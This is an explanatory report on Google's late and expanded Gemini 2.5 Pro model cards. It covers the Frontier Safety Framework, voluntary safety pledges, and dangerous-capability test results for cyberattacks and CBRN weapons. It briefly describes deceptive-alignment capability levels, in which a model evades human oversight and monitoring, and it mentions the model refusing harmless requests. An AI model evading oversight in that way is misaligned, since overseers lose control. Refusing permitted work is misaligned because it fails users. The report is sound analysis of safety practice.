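# Google's late and expanded model cards for Gemini 2.5, and whether its practice changed

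## Model cards, frontier safety tests and what Google had promised

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model from Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models. Google released it on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how the developer built the model, what it can do, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests. Google published a card with little detail 22 days later, and on 28 April added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Critics, later joined by about 60 UK parliamentarians, accused the company of breaking public safety pledges, which Google denied. Much of the dispute depends on the purpose of model cards, the way Google tests its strongest models and the wording of its pledges, all of which predate the launch.

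### The model card

The idea of model cards came largely from inside Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model should release a one- or two-page record with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses. People often date the paper to 2019 because its authors presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability that January.

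Mitchell and colleagues worried that people were finding out about faults too late. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with other researchers showed that such systems, which were already on the market, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to publish test results for separate groups of people in a model card with nine sections, ranging from basic details and intended uses to ethical considerations and caveats. They borrowed the entry on unsuitable uses from the warning labels on food and toys. A developer need not "compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques".

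The original design was made for narrow models. Its two worked examples are a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, and it has no heading for weapons or hacking. Developers of large language models kept the format and added those subjects later, often in much longer documents (some developers, including OpenAI, call these system cards). The cards remained linked to a model's release. Mitchell and colleagues set no deadline, but they wanted the documentation to accompany the model because their intended readers included software developers choosing a model and organizations deciding whether to adopt one.

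Outsiders depend on these documents more with a closed model such as Gemini, because they can study its answers to prompts but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers that training produces) or see what the company found before launch. In a report filed under an international code of conduct, Google wrote that its model cards provide "essential information on models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance" (Google, 2025). It referred readers to the cards and to its technical reports, the longer papers it publishes on whole model families, for the details and results of its safety evaluations.

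Interviewed for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI with cars and planes, saying nobody would rush one of those to market and look into its safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also quoted in the article, went further and took missing reports as a sign that companies are "releasing models too quickly". That inference is weaker, since a company can test thoroughly and be slow to write up the results. But until the report appears, outsiders have little way to tell whether the testing was inadequate or the report is just late.

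### Content-safety tests and frontier safety tests

"Safety performance" can refer to two different measurements. One comes from content-safety tests, in which testers try to prompt a model into breaking its developer's policies and measure how often it does. A lower rate is better. Google's policies cover areas such as child safety, suicide and self-harm, and the disclosure of personal details like Social Security numbers.

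Frontier safety tests measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, or how far it could get by itself. Testers therefore try to get the best possible performance out of the model. Google runs these tests with what it calls scaffolding, which is software around the model that can, for example, give it tools and let it work through a task in many steps.

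A model that refuses to write malicious code passes that item of a content-safety test, but the refusal is nearly worthless as evidence about whether it could write the code. Somebody may later find a way around the refusal, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards, and any ability the model had would remain. Good content-safety results therefore give little reassurance about dangerous capabilities.

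Google sometimes doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of safety evaluation. Its 2025 report puts "self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety harms, and persuasion" in a single list of risks for which it evaluates models. (Self-proliferation is a model's ability to spread copies of itself.) Readers who learn only that Google ran safety evaluations can't tell which kind it ran. The distinction mattered in April 2025, when Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card without any frontier safety results.

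### The Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out its rules for testing its strongest models. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version on 17 May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. At the time, it considered the risks the framework addresses "beyond the reach of present-day models". Version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), is dated 4 February 2025 and was current when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google DeepMind has since replaced it with versions 3.0 and 3.1.

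Version 2.0 covers four domains of risk. Three concern people misusing a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, for cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research to a destabilizing pace. The fourth, deceptive alignment, is the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google called its section on deceptive alignment exploratory and took no position on how likely that risk is.

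In each domain, Google defined one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google traces the main ways a model could cause such harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities it would need. Version 2.0 has seven CCLs.

| Domain | Critical capability level | What a model at this level could do |
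|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift 1 | Greatly increase a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event |
| Cyber | Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organizations |
| Cyber | Uplift 1 | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |
| Machine learning R&D | Uplift 1 | Accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
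| Machine learning R&D | Autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental reasoning 1 | Grasp its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental reasoning 2 | Do the same even while Google monitors its outputs, including its written reasoning |

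A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 when attackers can use it "to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", reducing their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more". According to the footnotes, high-impact attacks include those that steal sensitive information from an organization with strong defenses and those that have predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. The footnotes also give the baseline for the saving, which is an attacker with the AI and other tools of 2024.

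Suppose such an attacker would have to spend $1 million to break into a well-defended bank. A model at this level would cut that to $100,000 or less. This is a demanding standard because it applies to the "overall" cost. If writing the malicious code accounts for 30% of the cost, a model that does all of it for free saves only 30%, and the definition requires 90%. Applying the standard also takes a lot of judgment, because testers can't attack real banks to measure the saving. They have to give the model substitute tasks and estimate the saving from its scores.

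Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. Each has an alert threshold, a score at which the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is a safety buffer, which has to be wide enough to cover how much models improve between rounds. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the threshold. When a model crosses the threshold, which does not necessarily mean it has reached the CCL, Google assesses how close it is, with outside experts if needed. It then draws up a response plan for approval by a body such as its AGI Safety Council. Under the plan, Google may put deployment or further development on hold.

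If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must also argue, in a form others can assess, that its protections have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A governance body must find this argument, called a safety case, adequate before the model becomes generally available.

The commitments on timing and publication are softer. Google wrote that it intends to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might mark an exceptional jump in ability, but the framework does not require tests for each release or publication of the results. The section on disclosure deals mainly with governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. Google also described the framework as exploratory and warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers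 adopt similar ones. In early 2025, anyone who wanted to hold Google to publishing its test results had to rely on the pledges it had made alongside other companies.

### Experimental, preview and general availability

Google usually releases a Gemini model in stages, and it attached its safety-case requirement to the last stage, general availability. The framework defines this as public deployment for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". Production use means building the model into products that customers rely on. Google calls a version at this stage "stable" on its developer pages, and the version usually does not change.

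Experimental models come before stable ones. Google's *Experimental models*, a page for developers from about March 2025, explained that the company releases them to gather feedback and to get its latest work to developers quickly. Google might swap one for another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any would become stable. They were not for production use, yet they were "available for all users". Preview models come between experimental and stable models. Google's *Gemini models*, as the page stood in September 2025, said that they may be unsuitable for production and have tighter request limits, but that Google may charge for them. In practice, Google did not always keep experimental and preview models distinct. In the spring of 2025, the menu in its AI Studio labeled experimental models "Preview".

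The general public can use a model at any of these stages, which differ in how dependable the model is and how heavily a customer can use it. Google also has a more cautious kind of phased release, which its 2025 report describes as a way to reduce risk. It tests a system internally, then with trusted outside testers, then with a small portion of its users. An experimental model that any developer can call is well past that point. Whether such a launch counts as a public release under the pledges was later disputed.

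### The three pledges

The earliest of Google's promises dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration announced a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. Google endorsed them in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*. The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, the companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations that the company conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are explicitly included, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception covers information that would be dangerous to publish, and the sixth commitment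 has no exception for trade secrets. "Within scope" limits the pledge to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2 among the models then at that frontier.

The G7 governments followed with a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Under the third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems, and keep them up to date. The contents are similar to the White House list and include details of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, limitations in performance, and the results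 of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The third action has no exception for sensitive information, though the fourth, on sharing information with governments and other organizations, includes a line protecting intellectual property. Developers are to follow the whole code in a manner "commensurate to the risks".

Governments wrote that code, so Google is tied to it less directly than if it had signed it. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply. In February 2025, the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental body that runs a reporting scheme for the code, listed Google among the developers that had pledged to complete the first round. Google's resulting report is dated 22 April 2025.

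The third pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. The summit opened on 21 May 2024, though some press accounts put it in February 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published the same day, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a signatory. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained some additional signatories in February 2025. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google had published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

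AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph I the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage of a model's life, including "before deploying that model or system" and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing those risks. The words "if at all" leave a company free to involve no external actors, provided it says so.

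Neither paragraph contains an exception for sensitive information, but paragraph VII does. In it, the companies promised "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, but they may hold back whatever "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information", if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the fuller details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. By the text's definition, Google's home government is that of the United States. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes paragraphs I and VII in the same words, and they leave the question in its title unsettled.

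In the preamble to the Seoul text, the companies also made a promise closer to a model card, affirming that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and the uses for which a system is or is not appropriate. The quoted words come directly from the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, and the G7 code has almost the same wording. But no pledge mentions model cards by name or sets a date by which a report must appear. In the Seoul paragraphs on deployment, the word "before" applies only to assessing risks, which a company can do without publishing anything.

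None of the three was legally binding. The White House and Seoul texts describe their commitments as voluntary, and the G7 code offers "voluntary guidance". The Biden administration called the White House commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

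## Gemini 2.5 Pro's documents from launch to full card, March to June 2025

### Three weeks without a card

Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). He called the model Google's "most advanced model for complex tasks" and reported that it led several mathematics and science benchmarks and LMArena, a leaderboard that measures which models' answers people prefer. The post contains no safety results and does not mention a model card. The next day, Google added scores from a test of how well the model handles long inputs.

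At first, people could try Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, or in the Gemini app if they subscribed to Gemini Advanced. Within days Google opened it to the app's free users, of whom there were hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, dates free access to 25 March. Both accounts can be right, because the model was in AI Studio from the first day and Google had not yet introduced pricing.

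Criticism began the same week. The AI newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises* that the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark scores suggested it was better than those models, so outsiders had good reason to ask whether it was even closer to having that ability, and Google had published nothing that would help them answer.

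On 2 April, eight days after launch, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". The spokesperson added that the company had already tested the model through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's model cards use both terms mainly for tests of whether a model follows its content policies and describe frontier safety tests separately, so the statement did not make clear whether Google had finished testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the model was "experimental". Google had still not published a card when Nolan and Kahn's article came out on 9 April, 15 days after launch.

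### What the first card contained

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after launch. It describes the model that people had been using since March. Google ran the benchmarks on the experimental version of 25 March and later confirmed in a footnote that the preview and experimental versions were the same model.

Press accounts differ on the card's length. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, while TIME counted eight. The file has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last with little more than a short list of mitigations. TIME's count includes every page, and Kahn and Nolan's probably leaves out the cover and the last page.

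The first two numbered pages describe the model in general terms. The model accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Its architecture is a sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of input. Google did not disclose the model's size. The training data included publicly available web documents, code, images, audio and video, but Google did not give amounts or name sources. It said it had removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. The description of the hardware mostly covers the general advantages of Google's own chips.

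The benchmark section is much more specific. It has one page on methods and one with a table comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 12 benchmarks. Google explained which scores came from a single attempt, which were averages of several trials and which rival scores came from a public leaderboard. It also included unfavorable results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Gemini scored 63.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%.

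The safety section fills about two pages and mostly describes process. Google listed human and automated red teaming, tests during training, and assurance evaluations run by staff outside the development team. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the assurance data and made the release decisions.

The same list includes evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, with a link to version 2.0. This list comes from a copy of the card saved on 19 April, which still has the original date on its cover. The first version probably included the entry too, because Google would otherwise have had to add it within three days without changing the date. Any claim that the card never named the framework is therefore doubtful. But the card gave no score for these evaluations and did not report whether the model had reached an alert threshold or a critical capability level.

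The document's only numerical safety results were five figures from automated content-safety tests, each relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the assurance evaluations, Google reported "low violation rates" without stating the rates. It named two main safety limitations, both about excessive caution. The model sometimes refused harmless requests, and its refusals could sound "preachy". The document contained nothing about biological weapons or hacking.

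Google ended with a bulleted list of six kinds of mitigation, without explaining them. Some, such as supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), are ordinary steps in building a chatbot. Google did not say what it had done at those steps to make this model safer, or how well any of it had worked.

### "Once per model family" and Bankston's criticism

In a note at the front of the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with the next one to follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. It also planned separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon", but gave no date for either kind of report. Under this plan, the fullest account of the model would come only after general availability, regardless of how many people used it before then.

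Kevin Bankston, who had already criticized the card's absence, called the published card "meager documentation" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" in a thread on X that Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April. He was troubled by the delay and the missing results, such as those of red-teaming tests in which people try to get the model to give instructions for a biological weapon. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments.

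Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety testing, and might still not have finished. Or it might have finished the tests but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all users.

Later documents give the first explanation some support. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run evaluations and red-teaming exercises "prior to release", and it listed the framework tests among them. By 9 May it had removed both the words "prior to release" and the framework tests from this passage. It had also added that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it reason to expect the new model to stay below every critical capability level. Google would have needed that argument less if it had held full results for the new model on launch day. This evidence is weak,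 though, because the changes in wording may have been routine editing and Google gave no dates for the tests.

The second explanation fits the technical report, which Google did intend to hold until general availability, but it fits the frontier safety results less well. Google published those results 12 days after the first card, about seven weeks before the model became generally available, so if Google had a policy of waiting, it didn't follow that policy here. It may have changed its mind because of the criticism.

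Bankston also worried that the phrase "once per model family" might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions of a model, such as one adapted for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal, so the results for the original may not hold for the fine-tuned version.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), as updated on 26 June, gave no separate frontier safety results for Flash, a smaller model in the same family, and relied on those for 2.5 Pro. Google reasoned that Flash was less capable, so if Pro had not reached any critical capability level, Flash was unlikely to. That argument is sensible for a weaker model, but it would not work for a version of Pro that someone had trained further to break into computer networks, since that version could be better at hacking than the model Google had tested.

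### From the expanded card to general availability

Google added the frontier safety results to the model card on 28 April, 34 days after launch. Earlier that month, it had described them as a coming report. In the expanded card, which was 17 pages long by TIME's count, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical capability level but had crossed one alert threshold, for cyberattacks.

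Less than two weeks later, on 9 May (day 45), Google revised the card again to cover both the existing preview and a new one it had released, labeled 05-06 for 6 May. This revision, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), devotes more than half of its 17 numbered pages to frontier safety. It also lists the six types of harmful content that Google's policies cover, from child sexual abuse to medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The April card had included figures for violations of "safety policies" but no explanation of what those policies prohibited.

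In the revised card, Google removed the promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities and wrote instead that it may update model cards "from time-to-time". Near the end, it committed to keep "regularly performing" frontier safety evaluations but did not promise to publish the results. It kept the sentence about one technical report per model family.

In *Gemini 2.5*, a post for its developer conference that month, Google directed readers to the updated card, which it had not been able to do in March. It also said it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before answering.

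Google released another preview, labeled 06-05, in June. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Google kept posting new versions of a frontier model "with no real explanation" and automatically sending users' queries to them, which he doubted was responsible. Frequent replacement also means that readers of the documents have to check which version each result describes.

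Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June, day 84, according to Google Cloud's customer reference page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated the same day, so Google kept to the timetable it had announced in April. The report is about 70 pages long and also covers the 2.0 models. It includes frontier safety results and a section on tests by outside groups that Google did not name. The safety chapter gave Mowshowitz the impression that Google cared much more about avoiding embarrassment over everyday content than about frontier risks.

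The last document was a card for the finished model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a running list of the company's cards, dates the latest version for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27 June, 94 days after launch. Google may have dropped the "once per model family" sentence by then. The Flash card dated 26 June omits it and only recommends the technical report to readers who want more detail.

### How the content-safety figures changed

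All the figures in the table compare a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. A minus sign in the first three rows means fewer violations of Google's policies, and a plus sign in the last two means an improvement.

| Automated test | March model, card of 16 April | March model, card of 9 May | May preview, card of 9 May | Final model, technical report of 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
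| Text safety | -3.6% | -7.0% | -8.6% | -0.9% |
| Safety in multiple languages | -2.1% | -2.14% | -1.87% | -3.5% |
| Image safety | -4.2% | -0.8% | -2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

The first two columns of figures describe the same model. Between the two cards, its reported improvement in text safety almost doubled, while its reported improvement in image safety shrank by four-fifths and its gain in following instructions by two-thirds. Eleven of the 12 capability benchmarks appear in both cards, and the March model's scores are the same on all 11.

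The safety figures changed because Google had revised its tests. It wrote in the May card that it had refined its autorater, the automated system that judges whether an answer breaks a policy, to reduce false positives and false negatives, and had updated the question sets. It warned that the new results were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. The tone and multilingual figures match the old ones apart from rounding, so Google may not have changed those two tests.

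A new test can change a relative figure a lot because it rescores both models. Suppose the old image test found violations in 6% of the older model's answers and 1.8% of the newer one's, a difference of 4.2 points. If many of those violations were false alarms, a more accurate autorater might put the rates at 2% and 1.2%. The improvement would shrink to 0.8 points, even though neither model had changed and both now looked safer. Google's actual rates could be different, and because it published only the differences, outsiders can't tell which model's score moved.

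The same omission makes it hard to judge how large an improvement is. Google described the figures as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which most naturally means percentage points. A drop of 3.6 points could take a model from 4% to 0.4%, eliminating nine-tenths of its violations, or from 40% to 36.4%, eliminating less than a tenth. Google also didn't report how many questions it asked. On a test of 1,000 questions, the revised image result of -0.8% would be a difference of eight answers, which could be due to chance.

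The results also depend on which older model Google used for comparison. In the technical report, Gemini 2.5 Flash breaks the English text policies 8.2 points less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 2.5 Flash model card, published nine days later, compares it with Gemini 2.0 Flash instead, and there it breaks the text policies 8.7 points more often. Google had changed its tests here too, but the technical report also shows 2.0 Flash doing better than 2.5 Flash. Google published no such comparison between 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Pro, plausibly because it had released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

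The two cards show that, on both versions of Google's tests, the March model broke Google's content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a better tone and followed instructions better. The figures do not show how often it broke the policies, how serious the violations were or how it compared with other companies' models.

By June, the newer model did worse on one of the comparisons, with the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro breaking the image policies 1.8 points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google noted in the technical report that it had recently updated its text tests, but did not say the same of the image test. It said it had trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which can affect the automated scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". Google did not publish the answers, so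 outsiders could not check this judgment.

The technical report does include some actual violation rates, from a separate exercise in which Gemini models tried to provoke failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, since the exercise was designed to find failures.

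## What the expanded card reported on dangerous capabilities

The frontier safety results that Google added to the card on 28 April cover all seven critical capability levels (CCLs) in its framework. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them but had crossed the alert threshold for one, Cyber Uplift Level 1.

Google changed some of these results within two weeks. In the revision of 9 May, it corrected its scores for machine learning research and replaced those for deceptive alignment with results from new versions of the tests.

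### From test scores to a verdict

Google sets its alert thresholds well below the CCL. When a model scores below an alert threshold, Google concludes that the model has not reached the CCL, and that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach it.

The second conclusion follows only if progress is fairly smooth. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, the alert threshold is 50, and models gain at most 20 points between rounds. If a model scores 45, its successors can be assumed to stay below the CCL until the next round, because the best of them should score no more than 65. But if a new training method added 40 points at once, a successor could score 85 without any warning.

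Google calls this assumption "approximate continuity" and cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by its own researchers. In it, Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI systems will start to speed up AI research, leaving "very little calendar time to react". If that happens, a gap between the threshold and the CCL that was wide enough for one round of tests could be too narrow for the next. Google became a little more cautious about the inference. In May it wrote that it "can assume" later models will stay below a CCL, and in June only that they are "unlikely" to reach it.

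The assumption also affects when Google has to test a model. In the revised card, Google cited its tests of Gemini 2.0 as a reason to expect the new model to stay below every CCL. If that inference is sound, Google did not need any results for Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Tests of the new model would mainly support the same inference about later models, and Google could run them when the next round was due, even if that was weeks after launch.

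Google makes an exception for "exceptional capability jumps", after which it also tests. It is hard to say whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was one. In the June technical report, Google said it ran its full set of tests because the model showed "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. The larger the improvement, the less the older model's results reveal about the new one, and outsiders can't judge the size of a jump before they have the model.

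By Google's assessment, the prediction from Gemini 2.0 was right. The cyber alert doesn't refute it, because alerts are designed to go off before a model reaches the CCL. But after the alert, Google could no longer infer from the March model's cyber results that the next version would be safe, so it repeated some of the cyber tests on the May preview. It did not repeat the tests in the other three domains.

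### The cybersecurity alert

Google tested cybersecurity skills with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Google grades the challenges as easy (the level of a college student), medium (a graduate student) or hard (an experienced professional). On the older set, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard.

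Google used the older set only for Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which concerns cheap, complete attacks on weakly defended organizations. A model that fails these challenges probably can't carry out a whole attack alone. But it might still save a human attacker a lot of work at stages the challenges don't cover, so failing the older set doesn't rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1.

Google built a new benchmark for this, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) described shortly before the launch in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. Next they looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They then chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those stages, including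 reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection. Because the challenges came from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

Two of the 50 are trivial tasks that only check whether the model can follow instructions. Google's published scores cover the other 48.

| Model | Easy (8) | Medium (28) | Hard (12) | Total (48) |
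|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paper by Rodriguez and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March model, card of 9 May | 6 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview, card of 9 May | 5 | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical report of 17 June | 7 | 14 | 6 | 27 |

The March model's results were high enough to cross the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, which would mean cutting the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. The model still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considers representative of real attacks. But Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the level, and it started putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on protections. In the first retest, the May preview's total was almost the same, and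 Google reached the same conclusion.

Google did not explain how it infers money saved from the number of challenges solved. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed estimating savings by measuring how much time, effort and expertise a model saves at each bottleneck and combining the results into a "cost differential score", but Google published only the number of challenges solved in the card. Because the model failed 8 of 12 hard challenges, a 90% saving seems unlikely, but readers can't tell whether it would save an attacker 10% or 60%.

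Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reached a similar view in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman found Google's cyber scores "low enough to suggest" that its models lacked dangerous abilities, but objected that Google had not disclosed its thresholds or what would change its conclusion.

That was on 9 June. Eight days later, Google reported that the model had solved half of the hard challenges, which it called "surprisingly high aptitude". In explaining its verdict, Google now said the model struggled with "many" of them instead of "most", but the verdict stayed the same. Google published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether solving 8, 10 or all 12 hard challenges would have changed the verdict.

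Some of the increase may come from extra attempts. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. For the June results on the new benchmark, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and gave the comparison models 10 to 30. It had not stated the number of attempts in May. A model with a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 26% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 78% chance within 50. Allowing many attempts is sensible because real attackers can also try again, but the scores are only comparable if every model gets the same number.

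Google's reasoning about Autonomy Level 1 is weaker. In May, it ruled that level out because the model struggled with the hardest challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional. But the level concerns organizations with limited security, and breaking into one may not take an experienced professional. The March model had solved 10 of the 13 medium challenges on the older set. In June, Google gave a better argument, that the model failed to complete "roughly half" of the medium and hard challenges consistently. It also acknowledged that the older set now provided little information, since the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the hard ones were still too hard.

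Google announced the alert 34 days after it released the model. The alert was a warning about later versions and didn't mean that the March model was dangerous. But an early warning is meant to give people time to prepare, and the companies and governments that might have used that time to strengthen their defenses got the warning only after the model was public. Google has not said when it ran the tests, so it is unclear whether it knew about the alert at launch.

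### Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

For these weapons, Google used both multiple-choice tests and open-ended questions. It reported results on six multiple-choice tests from three outside benchmarks, covering subjects such as virology, laboratory protocols and gene cloning. It ran each benchmark 100 times, with the answers in a different order each time, so that a tendency to pick, say, the first answer would not raise the model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all six tests.

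Google described the knowledge in these tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A model that can't answer the questions is therefore unlikely to be much help to an attacker. But a high score doesn't show that a model could enable severe harm, because the model might still lack the other abilities an attacker needs.

The card gives no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether Gemini's scores were high or low. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human expert scores from other studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model, because the experts had to find every correct answer and Gemini only had to pick one. Even so, the scores are too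 high to rule out a danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which draws partly on the Gemini card, describes AI systems, not only Gemini, as clearly exceeding expert scores on most such benchmarks.

The verdict therefore depends mainly on the open-ended questions. Experts in biology, radiology and nuclear science asked the model about separate steps toward a weapon and judged how accurate, complete and usable its answers were. Some questions were at a beginner's level, and others would challenge someone with a PhD and years of experience. Google reported that some answers were precise and "potentially actionable", but that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with all the key bottlenecks. Google did not publish the questions, the experts' grades or the number of experts. It asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons and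 left that subject to external testers.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google had not explained what result would count as dangerous. Google might think that the model is weaker than a human expert, or that even a model stronger than an expert would be safe, and these positions would require different evidence.

Google also argued that people could already get many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0. That is a poor argument for this CCL, because a footnote in the card sets the baseline as an attacker who uses no generative AI, so help from Gemini 2.0 counts toward the total. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, Mowshowitz worried about "frog boiling". If Google judges each model against the one before, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single model seeming to cause it.

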